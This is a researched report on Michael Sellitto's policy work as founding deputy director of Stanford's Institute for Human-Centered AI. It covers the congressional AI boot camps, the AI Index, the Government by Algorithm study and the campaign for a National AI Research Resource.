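# Michael Sellitto's policy work at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI

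## The institute, Sellitto's job and who led its policy work

Stanford University launched the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in March 2019 to advance AI research, education, policy and practice. Michael Sellitto, a former White House cybersecurity official, was its first staff member and founding deputy director. He stayed until June 2022, when he joined the AI company Anthropic. During those years HAI taught congressional staff and foreign officials about AI, campaigned for a government-backed computing service for academic researchers, and proposed a research laboratory that the United States and allied countries would fund and govern together.

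Several people led parts of HAI's policy work, and little of the public record concerns Sellitto directly. He was deputy director of the whole institute, and policy was a small part of its work at first.

### What Stanford set up in 2019

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy had the idea for the institute in 2016, according to The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019). Li is a computer scientist who had directed Stanford's AI laboratory and helped create ImageNet, a database of labeled images that did much to start the current era of AI. Etchemendy is a philosopher and a former provost of Stanford, the university's chief academic officer. The two became HAI's co-directors. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) also lists the computer scientists Christopher Manning and James Landay as founders.

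Stanford announced the plan five months before the launch, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018). The piece tied the phrase "human-centered" to three ideas: AI should incorporate more of the versatility and depth of the human intellect; people developing AI should keep studying its effects on society and let what they learn guide the work; and AI should enhance people rather than diminish or replace them. Policy work follows most directly from the second idea, and one of the initiative's five founding goals was to "promote real-world actions and policies."

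Adams reported in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the university's own announcement, that 200 faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools were participating. HAI planned to hire at least 20 more and had already supported about 55 research teams. Etchemendy told Adams that the institute's biggest role would be reaching out to companies, universities, governments and civil society. He said HAI did not have the answers but could bring the right people together to look for them.

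Most members of the advisory council were technology executives or investors. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, chaired it. The other 16 members included Jeff Dean of Google, Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Eric Horvitz and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. The council soon broadened somewhat. The institute's first annual report (Stanford HAI, 2021) lists former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the union leader Mary Kay Henry as members, as well as Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer. HAI's annual reports give no sign that the council set policy positions, but the institute wanted to advise governments on AI and was taking advice from people whose companies sold it.

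In the 2019–20 academic year Stanford HAI spent $153,212 on "policy programs and research dissemination", under 2% of its $9.8 million total. Partnerships, communications and engagement cost about $2 million. Some policy salaries may sit under other headings, such as operations, so the $153,212 probably understates what the institute spent on policy. Still, it suggests that policy was a minor program when Sellitto was building up the institute.

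### A diplomat as deputy director

Sellitto came to Stanford from diplomacy. He had been special assistant to Deputy Secretaries of State William Burns and Antony Blinken, whom he advised on South and Central Asia, cyber policy and counterterrorism. From 2015 to 2018 he was director for cybersecurity policy on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. He led the council's international work on cybersecurity and promoted a framework for strategic stability in cyberspace to other governments. According to his profile on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), he also led negotiations to set up cybersecurity partnerships with other countries.

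This experience was in explaining a new technology to governments and getting them to agree, not in AI research. HAI later attempted something similar with its international proposal.

The strongest description of Sellitto's work at HAI is one sentence in *Michael Sellitto*, his biography on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct senior fellow. According to the biography, he was HAI's first staff member and was "instrumental" in designing and carrying out the institute's strategic plans and in "establishing HAI's global reputation among policymakers".

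HAI described a more managerial job. In its *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022), the institute credited Sellitto with leading it through a growth phase in which it more than doubled in size during the pandemic, though it is unclear whether "size" means staff, budget or programs. In the same entry, HAI noted that he co-authored the AI Index, a yearly report of data on AI, and co-chaired an OECD expert group on how countries carry out their national AI policies.

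When HAI made Russell Wald deputy director in November 2023, it put him in charge of research, education, policy, corporate programs and administration. If the job had the same scope when Sellitto held it, the policy staff worked under him. That is a guess, though, and HAI's annual reports list staff by title without showing who reported to whom.

Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) lists him as deputy director "through June 2022" and records his move to Anthropic that month as head of geopolitics and security. He probably joined HAI in late 2018 or early 2019, though no biography gives a month. He left the White House in 2018, and the words "founding" and "first staff member" suggest that he started around the time of the launch. Adams did not mention him in the launch announcement, which introduced the co-directors, associate directors, advisers and distinguished fellows. HAI's current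 profile page for him has summaries of two publications but no account of his career.

### Who led the policy work

Li and Etchemendy were the public face of HAI's policy work. They signed Stanford HAI's *Announcing the HAI Policy Brief Series* (2020), the letter that opened the series, and Li later joined the federal task force that studied a national computing resource for AI researchers.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies how government agencies use technology, was the first faculty leader with a specific policy assignment. HAI made him an associate director in December 2019. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019), his job was to promote the institute's engagement with local, national and global policymakers. Ho wrote about the federal government's use of AI for the policy brief series and co-wrote the blueprint for the research cloud. When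 he stepped down as associate director in 2023, HAI credited his research with taking the research cloud "from concept to a proposal before Congress".

Russell Wald joined HAI in 2020. The Milken Institute and the National Security Institute both describe him as its first director of policy. He had spent the previous four years running government relations for the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, covering national security, cyber and technology policy. The program then grew quickly. HAI published ten policy briefs in the 2020–21 academic year, and in early 2021 it set up three policy committees, chaired by professors Curtis Langlotz (healthcare), Amy Zegart (international security) and David Engstrom (technology governance). Wald is now HAI's executive director. Since May 2026, when Stanford merged its data science initiative into HAI, Landay has directed the combined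 institute, and Li and the former Stanford president John Hennessy have chaired its advisory council.

Sellitto's role is the hardest of the five to determine. The policy chapters of the 2020–21 and 2021–22 annual reports name many professors and fellows but not Sellitto. They don't name Wald either, though nobody doubts that Wald ran the policy team. Universities tend to credit faculty, so Sellitto's absence from those chapters is weak evidence about how much he did.

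### Two claims to the same credit

HAI and CNAS appear to credit different people for HAI's standing in policy. CNAS credits Sellitto with establishing HAI's reputation among policymakers. In its announcement of Wald's promotion, HAI wrote that Wald "established HAI's policy and society initiative" and "created the impactful congressional boot camp", a short course at Stanford for House and Senate staff (Stanford HAI, 2023).

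Neither text is a neutral source. Think tanks commonly use biographies that their fellows supply, and an employer announcing a promotion has good reason to describe the employee generously. The weight each claim deserves depends on how much other evidence supports it.

There is a good deal of evidence for Wald's role in the policy initiative. Two outside organizations describe him as the first person to hold the job, the policy briefs and committees began after he arrived, and he co-wrote HAI's main policy papers. Ho already had a policy assignment when Wald came, but Wald seems to have turned scattered faculty work into a program with its own staff and publications.

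Wald told VentureBeat that the boot camp series began in 2014 with a course on cybersecurity, and that the first one on AI took place in 2019. He "spearheaded" the cyber boot camp while at Hoover, according to Stanford Law School's *Policy Director for Human-Centered AI Initiative (HAI)*. But Herbert Lin and Andrew Grotto led the 2019 course, which HAI sponsored together with Hoover and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Li and Etchemendy both spoke at it. The organizers' account, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (2019), mentions neither Wald nor Sellitto.

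HAI has since softened its wording. Wald's current biography, Stanford HAI's *Russell Wald*, describes him as having "co-founded" Stanford's boot camp. The milestones in Stanford HAI's *About* date the institute's own version to 2022. "Created" is fair for that version but too strong for the whole series. The 2022 course ran in August, two months after Sellitto left. He may have helped plan it, but there is no evidence that he did.

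There is less evidence for Sellitto's claim, partly because a reputation is harder to document than a course or a committee. CNAS gives no example. The main support is that for most of 2019 HAI had no policy director and no associate director with a policy brief, but it did have a deputy director who had just left the National Security Council. He probably handled many of the first contacts with officials. The OECD post is firmer evidence, since he led a group concerned with how governments carry out their AI policies. HAI's own praise, that he "significantly" expanded its external reach, is consistent with both but adds no detail.

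Both claims can be true. Wald has the stronger claim to having led the organized program, especially in Washington. Sellitto's claim is most plausible for the institute's first year and for its relations with foreign governments, but there it rests mostly on inference.

### Compute, federal money and lobbying

Much of HAI's policy work concerned compute, the processing power that researchers need to train and run AI models. Large models need many specialized chips working together for long periods. The biggest technology companies own these chips in large numbers, while university researchers mostly have to rent time on them or win it as a grant. HAI gave out such grants as cloud computing credits. In 2020–21, 28 Stanford faculty members finished 52 projects on $2 million of Amazon credits, or about $38,000 per project. Google's credits were capped at $100,000 per recipient for the year.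 Li and Etchemendy wrote in the same report that the cost of technical AI research had "skyrocketed". Stanford could use corporate gifts to offset some of that cost, but poorer universities had fewer resources to do so.

A public remedy needs Congress, which normally funds a program in two steps. It first passes an authorization, a law that creates the program or permits an agency to run it, often with a suggested budget. It then provides the money through a separate law, called an appropriation. A program can be authorized and then wait years for money, or get far less than the authorized sum. In January 2021 Congress authorized a task force to study a National AI Research Resource, the federal name for the research cloud, but the law did not fund the resource itself.

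University policy work differs from lobbying in its purpose and in the rules that apply. A lobbyist is paid to contact officials on behalf of a client or employer to influence a law or government decision. Above certain thresholds, lobbyists must register and report their work. Publishing research, testifying at a committee's request and teaching congressional staff generally fall outside that definition. Universities also lobby, usually through separate government relations offices, and US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do.

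The House of Representatives applies the distinction to travel. Wald signed the forms in Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024) for that year's boot camp. They require the sponsor to declare that no registered lobbyist is paying for any part of the trip. Most organizations that employ a lobbyist may invite House staff only to a one-day event, with at most two nights' lodging. Universities are in a separate category without that limit, and Stanford's guests stayed three nights.

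Wald told VentureBeat the purpose was to give staff the tools to think critically, without telling them what to do. In practice, HAI sometimes also told them what to do. In 2021–22 it held two events to promote the National AI Research Resource and "combat false narratives" about it, and listed them under education and training for policymakers. Stanford researchers were among those who stood to gain computing time if Congress approved the resource.

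## How HAI taught and informed policymakers

While Sellitto was deputy director, HAI taught short courses for congressional staff, funded research on the government's use of AI, and published the AI Index. Sellitto wrote about the research and helped oversee the Index. His role in the courses, if any, is unknown.

### The boot camps

HAI was a junior partner in its first course for Congress, the Cyber and AI Boot Camp of August 2019. Herbert Lin and Andrew Grotto, who led it for the three Stanford sponsors, had inherited a series about cybersecurity, and much of the three-day program was still about hacking. In the main exercise, as described by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, staffers played the managers of a fictional hospital hit by ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. They had to decide whether to pay while protecting patient data, keeping surgery going and answering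 urgent questions from the hospital's board. One staffer was "100% against" paying as a policy person but had to support it in the hospital role. Lin hoped the exercise would give congressional staff, who usually ask the questions, some empathy for the people who have to answer them.

In the AI sessions, Emma Brunskill, a Stanford computer scientist, explained how machine learning can encode biases and how unbalanced data can make a system unfair to some groups. Li described hospital sensors that remind staff to wash their hands, then urged the staffers to help clear a path for researchers and entrepreneurs. At a dinner for 150 guests, Etchemendy said he worried most that AI would increase inequality by leaving more money with the owners of the machines. Reid Hoffman, the investor who chaired HAI's advisory council, warned against letting fear hold AI back. He argued that nobody would have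 electricity if its developers had first had to prove that it could never do harm.

HAI ran the August 2022 camp itself and made it entirely about AI. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022), 25 staffers from both parties and both chambers of Congress attended. The program, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), began with an overview of the field by Peter Norvig, a Google researcher and HAI fellow. Later sessions covered safety, data, jobs, disinformation, competition with China, climate, schools and healthcare. One was on foundation models, large systems that developers train once on a huge amount of data and then adapt to many uses. Sellitto, who had left in June, was not on the agenda or among the 14 staff members HAI thanked by name for organizing the camp.

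HAI has given two different dates for the start of its congressional boot camp. In 2022 it called that year's camp "inaugural", and a photo caption in the camp's program credited the 2019 event to Hoover. But Stanford HAI (2023) wrote that it had "launched the congressional boot camp in 2019 with 24 attendees." Since HAI only co-sponsored the 2019 course, 2022 is the better date for its own program. However, the institute's 2023 total of 76 participants adds up only if it includes the 24 from 2019, along with 24 in 2022 and 28 in 2023. That sum also implies that there was no camp in 2020 or 2021, during the pandemic.

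LegiStorm (2024), a company that tracks congressional staff, made its own count from the travel disclosures that staffers must file.

| Camp | HAI's figure | LegiStorm's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (co-sponsored) | 24 | – |
| 2022 | 25 | 24 |
| 2023 | 28 | 32 |
| 2024 | – | 27 |
| 2026 | 24 (biographies in the program) | – |

Attendance in 2025 is unclear, as is the reason for the gap in 2023, but the camp stayed small while demand grew. Applications rose 40% in 2023, the first summer after ChatGPT came out. By 2024 other universities were offering similar training. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) described sessions by Princeton and a meeting in Washington where Johns Hopkins taught about 50 staffers. Wald told VentureBeat that he would not hold Stanford's camp in Washington because daily life would get in the way, and people who get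 on a plane are more committed. That choice limits how many staffers can attend. In 2022 Stanford spent $51,349 on travel for 24 staffers, or about $2,140 each, according to LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA*.

The effects of the teaching are much harder to judge. HAI points to its students' later careers. Wald said that one 2019 participant had joined President Biden's cabinet, presumably the trade representative Katherine Tai, and that others had taken leadership positions at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office. The camp therefore reached people who later had influence, but it recruits mid-level and senior staff, many of whom would have risen anyway, and their careers are not evidence that the course changed any bill.

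HAI also invited officials to larger events. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, spoke at its first conference on ethics, policy and governance in October 2019. The Stanford Daily's *Second day of HAI conference features discussion of AI, innovation, art* (2019) lists sessions on elections, AI safety and facial recognition. By August 2022, HAI had co-hosted a symposium on AI and the economy at the Department of Commerce with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Sellitto's part in either event, if any, is unknown.

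### Research on the government's own AI

Sellitto's part in publicizing HAI's research is better documented. In February 2020 he wrote Stanford HAI's *New HAI-Funded Research Explores AI in Governance*, an interview with Daniel Ho about *Government by Algorithm*, a report published the day before. HAI had funded the study with a seed grant in March 2019, the month the institute launched. Ho led it with the law professors David Engstrom of Stanford and Catherine Sharkey of New York University (NYU) and the California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Thirty Stanford students of law, computer science and engineering and five NYU law students worked on it.

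The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, commissioned the report. The researchers canvassed 142 federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies and found that 45% had experimented with AI. They then studied several in depth.

Ho described this result in the interview as "nearly half of federal agencies we examined". Sellitto went further in his introduction, saying that nearly half of all federal agencies were "already employing AI", but the study did not cover the whole government, and an agency that has tried a tool may not rely on it. HAI's summary for policymakers, *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (2020), was more restrained, reporting that few agencies used AI with anything like the sophistication of private companies.

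The Securities and Exchange Commission could use AI to narrow the search for insider trading, and the Social Security Administration was using language processing to make disability decisions faster and more accurate. Some of the problems were legal, because government agencies have to explain their decisions, which becomes harder as software replaces human judgment. One agency could not explain its errors because it had no access to a proprietary program's source code. Ho told Sellitto that publishing code is not always a good solution, since tax cheats could study a model built to catch them.

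The study's main proposal was to benchmark AI tools against people. An agency that used AI to help decide benefit claims, for instance, would reserve some claims for ordinary human decisions and compare the outcomes. If similar claims came out differently, officials would have a reason to look for bias, arbitrariness or error. Ho called this a "human-alongside-the-loop" approach. It can work even when the code is secret, but the agency would have to assign claims at random, or nearly so, for the comparison to be fair. A difference in outcomes also would not prove that the AI was at fault, since the human officials might be the biased ones.

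Sellitto's article made legal research easy for a busy official to use, with a short introduction, plain questions, and answers that ended in a recommendation. The article doesn't show that he shaped the study. Ho said at the end that HAI was still "building out a policy initiative", which helps date the institute's policy program.

### The AI Index

Ho told Sellitto that the government had to track and understand its use of AI before it could guide that use. The AI Index applied the same reasoning to the whole field. It began in 2017 as an offshoot of a long-running Stanford study of AI. Its staff compile existing figures from scattered sources, including job advertisements, investment records, university surveys, legislative records and databases of scientific papers, into one yearly report. A steering committee of academics and people from industry oversees the work.

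Sellitto sat on that committee for the 2021 edition and was one of the report's 13 authors. Others included Etchemendy, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic that year. The report does not specify what each author contributed.

Several of the 2021 figures concerned policy. Mentions of AI in the US congressional record more than tripled between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 Congresses. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had since published their own. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went into industry rose from 44% in 2010 to 65% in 2019.

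HAI offered this data as a service because few legislative offices could collect it themselves, and they often had to rely on companies or headlines instead. Staff from either party could use the figures without accepting a policy recommendation. HAI's teachers also used the Index. At the 2022 boot camp, Ho cited its finding that under 2% of new AI PhDs took government jobs to argue for partnerships between agencies and universities. Daniel Zhang, who had managed the Index, was by then running HAI's policy research.

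Even accurate numbers depend on what an institution chooses to count. A tally of mentions in Congress treats a detailed bill and a passing remark alike, so it measures attention better than understanding. The figure on PhDs is more useful, but it also supports HAI's own position that universities were losing talent and needed help.

### How neutral was the teaching?

Wald argued for the boot camp by saying that a university teaches, while a company such as Microsoft ultimately wants to sell products. He also told VentureBeat that he personally worked to keep the group bipartisan, and that HAI sought a mix by race, gender and chamber. The parties were almost evenly represented. LegiStorm counted 13 Democratic and 11 Republican staffers in 2022, 15 and 16 in 2023, and 13 of each in 2024. In 2026, 11 staffers came from Democratic offices, 10 from Republican offices and three from congressional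 committees.

Having Democrats and Republicans attend the same sessions protects well against favoring a party but does little to prevent favoring an industry. In August 2023, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post wrote that "for an academic event, the camp was also inextricably tied to industry," in a report quoted at length in the political newsletter *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023). Li had worked at Google Cloud and served on Twitter's board. Hoffman was an HAI donor, and his start-up Inflection AI had released a chatbot that May. James Manyika of Google spoke at the camp, as did executives from Meta and Anthropic.

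HAI's syllabus, attached to a filing with the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), supports this. Manyika sat on HAI's advisory council, as did Heidi Roizen, a venture capitalist on the industry panel. Clark, who was also on that panel, was a co-founder of Anthropic and co-chair of the AI Index steering committee. The staffers were therefore hearing from companies through people who also helped run or advise the institute teaching them. But Stanford had invited investors before HAI existed. Marc Andreessen spoke at the 2017 cyber camp, according to Campus Technology's *Stanford Hosts Cyber Bootcamp for Congressional Staffers* (2017).

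Still, most of the teachers were academics, and some gave advice that technology companies would dislike. At the 2022 camp, Percy Liang, who directs HAI's center on foundation models, criticized the secrecy of the largest developers and compared their control of the best models to private ownership of every road. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at HAI, suggested society-wide limits on data collection and a tax on data. These sessions are evidence against the idea that donors dictated the content, and also against Wald's claim that HAI did not tell people what to do.

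In 2023 most sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. HAI exempted the industry panel and the keynote dinner and told staffers that journalists might attend both, so outsiders had a better chance of checking what the executives said than what the professors said.

The best evidence on who paid for the 2023 camp is secondhand. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, an automated summary that appears to draw on Tiku's article, reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid most of the cost. The foundation was built on a technology publisher's fortune, and its president, Vilas Dhar, had spoken on the 2022 industry panel. The summary also reports Wald's statement that his division takes no corporate funding.

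Stanford's filing with the House seems to conflict with this. The university called itself the "sole sponsor" and named no others, although the form asks sponsors to list anyone whose money was intended to finance the trip. Both accounts could be true if the foundation supported HAI's policy work in general and HAI then chose to spend the money on the camp. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the terms of the grant.

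Wald's rule also covered only his own division. HAI as a whole accepted corporate money. In The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024), Landay said that companies hear how HAI sees the issues and "also help fund research at Stanford." Keeping that money out of the policy budget removes the most direct form of influence, but the institute still has an interest in staying on good terms with its donors.

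In 2026, a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies, including Google and Nvidia, that were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules, according to Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026). Stanford's camp that August was far more academic, with sessions on data, safety, law and energy. But its keynote dinner, titled "The New American Industrial Era", featured Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

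The camps most consistently advocated for universities. In its welcome note to the 2026 class, HAI argued that American leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". The class included staffers from the committees that decide how much to spend on that research.

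## The campaign for a national AI research cloud

HAI's biggest request to Congress was for the National Research Cloud, which would give academic researchers computing power and government data. Sellitto argued for it publicly, but Li, Etchemendy, Wald and Ho did most of the documented work. Congress ordered a study of the idea, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, has run a small version since 2024. A bill to make it permanent has not become law.

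### The problem and the letter

Li and Etchemendy called for the cloud in March 2020 in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource*. They argued that academics were losing access to the compute and large datasets that advanced AI research requires. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train a single chatbot, Meena, about 40 times what the average Stanford project received in Amazon credits the following year.

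*Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), HAI's later blueprint for the cloud, gave more evidence. It cited an estimate that DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero cost more than $25 million to train, when Carnegie Mellon University's whole Robotics Institute had a yearly budget of $90 million. It also cited OpenAI's list of 15 well-known AI advances between 2012 and 2018, of which universities produced four, none after 2014. OpenAI made the list to show the growing role of computing power, so it is better evidence of who could afford large experiments than of who had the best ideas.

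HAI started organizing support in 2019, when Sellitto was deputy director and Wald had not yet arrived. The presidents and provosts of 22 universities agreed to sign a joint letter to the president and Congress. It is unclear when, or whether, HAI released the letter. Li and Etchemendy wrote in March 2020 that they were holding it back while universities dealt with the pandemic, but Ho and colleagues wrote that HAI published it that month. Li and Etchemendy are probably right about March, since they were describing their own decision at the time.

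The signers represented 22 of the country's top 30 computer science universities, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021). Their support made the cloud look like more than a Stanford project, though it came from leading universities rather than the poorer colleges that stood to gain the most.

### The 2020 law and Sellitto's interview

Congress passed the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in December 2020 as part of the annual defense bill, which became law in January 2021. Stanford lobbied for the act. Wald built a coalition of universities, companies and civil society groups and lobbied Congress himself, as the blueprint discloses.

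Two months after the bill became law, HAI interviewed Sellitto and Andrew Grotto, who had co-led the 2019 boot camp, for *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The interview is the most direct known statement of Sellitto's policy views from his time at the institute.

Sellitto called the law the most substantial package of AI measures Congress had produced. He saw great potential in a new White House office for AI because it would sit close to the president, but he said its success would depend on which problems it chose and how well it built alliances inside the government. He said HAI could "take some credit for the idea" of the cloud, but pointed out that the cloud had no funding yet.

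Sellitto argued that AI had upset a productive division of labor. In the past, the government paid for university research and sometimes for expensive tools, such as Stanford's linear accelerator. Academics came up with innovations, and companies turned them into products. With AI, companies owned most of the computing power. Elite universities could probably still raise the money for ambitious projects, he said, but many other colleges could not.

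He also thought researchers were working with the wrong data. They went to companies such as Google and Facebook because those companies had so much data, but he said much of it had little value to society. The government had weather records that could help predict storms and crop yields, and a vast amount of health data from Medicare, Medicaid and the Veterans Administration. Researchers found this data very hard or impossible to get, and Sellitto wanted them to have affordable access that protected privacy.

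Li and Etchemendy had told the same history a year earlier, with many of the same examples, so Sellitto was mostly presenting the institute's position on the cloud.

His comments on regulation seem to be more his own. Asked about Silicon Valley's resistance to regulation, he said much of the worry was about badly drafted rules that were too prescriptive to allow innovation. He said that identifying risks early and agreeing on solutions could avoid some of those problems, and that regulation has tended to favor big incumbent companies. Grotto shared that concern but warned against ignoring small companies, which can also do serious harm with AI. Sellitto's approach relies on companies keeping their agreements, and he did not discuss what should happen if they don't.

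His own priority was to put principles into practice. He said that, by some counts, more than 200 sets of AI principles and guidelines already existed. Everybody agrees that AI should be "explainable", for example, but people will expect different explanations from a medical device, a hiring tool and a self-driving car. He wanted academics and policymakers to work out these differences in detail.

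### How the cloud would work

HAI followed its success in Congress with a Stanford course on how to design the cloud, which led to the blueprint published in October 2021. Its main authors were Ho, Wald, the privacy researcher Jennifer King and Christopher Wan, a law and business student. Sellitto was not an author, but he was thanked in it for his help and feedback and listed as a participant in an August 2021 workshop. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reviewed the full draft.

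Access would start with principal investigators, the people a university certifies to lead research projects, usually faculty members. They could come from any field that uses AI and could bring in their students. Ho and colleagues did not want to open the cloud to every student at first, because the United States has nearly 20 million of them. They also left out businesses, because the country has more than 31 million small companies and officials would have had to decide which were doing research.

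Every eligible researcher would get a basic amount of compute without a competition, and those who needed more would apply. Canada's national service, Compute Canada, already worked this way. It gave all eligible faculty a default amount, and about 15% won more in a yearly competition. In 2021, 80 volunteer experts helped review some 650 applications over five months. Reviewing every request in the United States would have taken far more work.

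Data was the harder problem because the Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share personal records, and the government deliberately has no central store of them. Ho and colleagues proposed several levels of access. Researchers could use public government data by default and would apply, project by project, for anything more sensitive. The cloud would begin with low- and moderate-risk data, such as satellite images, and leave tax and veterans' records for later. Agencies that shared valuable new datasets would get computing time in return.

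To protect privacy, the cloud would not accept data that identified individuals. Researchers would use sensitive material inside virtual "data safe rooms", where staff could monitor their work. Agencies could also ask for technical protections such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about any one person. Ho and colleagues warned that such methods could not replace rules about who gets access. Anyone requesting restricted data or extra compute would also have to write a statement on their project's ethical effects. For ordinary use, officials would investigate only after a complaint, partly to keep the government from deciding which research was acceptable.

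The authors recommended starting with federally funded research centers at the agencies that held the data. Outside organizations run such centers for the government. In the long run, a partnership of agencies, academics and technology companies would take over. The authors did not want the cloud to be its own federal agency, because the Privacy Act would then make it harder to combine data.

### Renting or building the computers

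The government could either rent computing power from companies such as Amazon or build its own machines. Ho and colleagues recommended renting at first, because building a large system would take about two years and researchers already knew the software. Meanwhile, the government would test whether public machines could do the same job.

Their own figures showed that renting would be much more expensive. They compared Summit, a $200 million supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with five years of renting similar machines from Amazon at a 10% discount, which one major university had negotiated. Renting would cost 7.5 times as much as Summit if researchers used the machines constantly, and 2.8 times as much if use fluctuated dramatically. The gap narrows because a renter can stop paying for idle machines.

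Under constant use, the government would need an 88% discount for renting to cost the same as Summit. The 7.5 figure already includes a 10% discount, so renting at full price would cost 7.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 8.3 times as much as Summit, and the government would break even at about 12% of that price. Under fluctuating use, the break-even discount would be about 68%, if the 2.8 figure also includes the 10% discount.

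These estimates are rough. They mostly leave out data storage, where Compute Canada had found an even bigger price gap. They also assume that prices stay the same for five years, and they may omit some of the cost of running a public system. But other comparisons also found that ownership was cheaper. Purdue University's own cluster was between 2.7 and 5.5 times cheaper than the commercial services, and Virginia Tech's was almost nine times cheaper than Amazon. Organizations that run their own computers may favor ownership, but the differences are probably too large for this bias to explain.

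### The pilot and the bill

The task force proposed a national resource, and the NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order President Biden signed in 2023, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (2024) reports that the pilot began with six national supercomputers, including two at the center. More than 25 companies and nonprofits have also taken part, and the pilot has supported over 800 research projects, according to the NSF. These figures show real demand, but not how much compute a typical project received.

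Making the program permanent has been slower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025 to establish the NAIRR by law. The new version let the program accept donations from companies and did not set a funding level. Both features worried the Computing Research Association. It warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that if Congress did not provide money, the NSF would have to take it from other work, and that private gifts were unlikely to fill the gap.

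The House science committee approved an amended version by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, 2026. As of early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no later action. Four senators had introduced their own version in April.

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) differs from HAI's blueprint in several ways. Students and educators could apply directly, as could small businesses that have received federal funding. An office inside the NSF would oversee the program and could hire outside organizations to run parts of it. It could charge fees but would have to offer some free access. The bill sets no budget. It lists data among the resources offered but does not require agencies to share their records, so it would do little to open up the health data that Sellitto wanted researchers to use.

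The NSF has gone ahead without the law. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million award to run a NAIRR operations center with its Texas counterpart (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The center will build a single website for users, offer training and support, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply computers. The NSF is also starting a separate $100 million program for regional computing hubs, beginning with 10 (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The NAIRR therefore has money for day-to-day operations, but no law obliges the NSF to continue it.

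### Would it help?

Critics worried that a program meant to reduce universities' dependence on big technology companies would end up paying those companies. Ho and colleagues replied that the government could hardly avoid paying them, since it would have to buy chips from a concentrated industry even if it built its own machines. That is true, but their own cost estimates show that the companies could earn much more from renting out machines every year than from selling them once.

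HAI also had a conflict of interest, because Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were giving it money or computing support. The blueprint discloses this and says that no donor took part in the research. The cost comparison is some evidence of independence, because it makes the donors' services look expensive, but the recommendation to rent first would still have brought them business.

The pilot reduced this problem by using public supercomputers and contributions from companies. But contributions create a different kind of dependence, because companies can decide what to offer and when to stop. Companies may also gain future customers among the researchers who learn to use their products.

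Another objection is that giving more people access to compute does not make AI companies accountable. The August workshop included people from AI Now and Data & Society, two research institutes that study the social effects of technology. Ho and colleagues largely conceded the point, writing that the cloud would not break up concentrated power in the industry, prevent unethical uses of AI or force companies to check their systems for bias. But they argued that it would let more independent researchers look for such problems.

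This defense is reasonable but limited. Compute helps researchers test models they can already obtain, but it does not give them access to a company's private model or training data, or require anyone to act on what they find. That kind of accountability needs regulation, which HAI was not asking for in this campaign.

The hardest objection to answer is that the sums are too small. Ho and colleagues reported that five large technology companies spent a combined $80 billion on research and development in 2018. Their average of $16 billion was about 16 times the $973 million the White House announced for all nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2020, though the companies' budgets covered much more than AI. The new operations center will get $7 million a year to run the service, less than a third of the estimated cost of training AlphaGo Zero. Other programs and partners will provide the computers.

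Supporters can answer that most academics are not trying to build the largest models. Compute Canada found that many research groups needed only the default amount of computing, and a modest grant can be enough for a medical study or a test for bias. This is a good argument for the NAIRR as it exists, but the campaign promised more in 2020 and 2021, when Li and Etchemendy used the cost of a Google chatbot to show what academics could no longer afford and Sellitto spoke of a lost balance between universities and industry. A program of this size can bring more people into AI research, but it cannot restore that balance.

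## International research cooperation and Sellitto's later work at Anthropic

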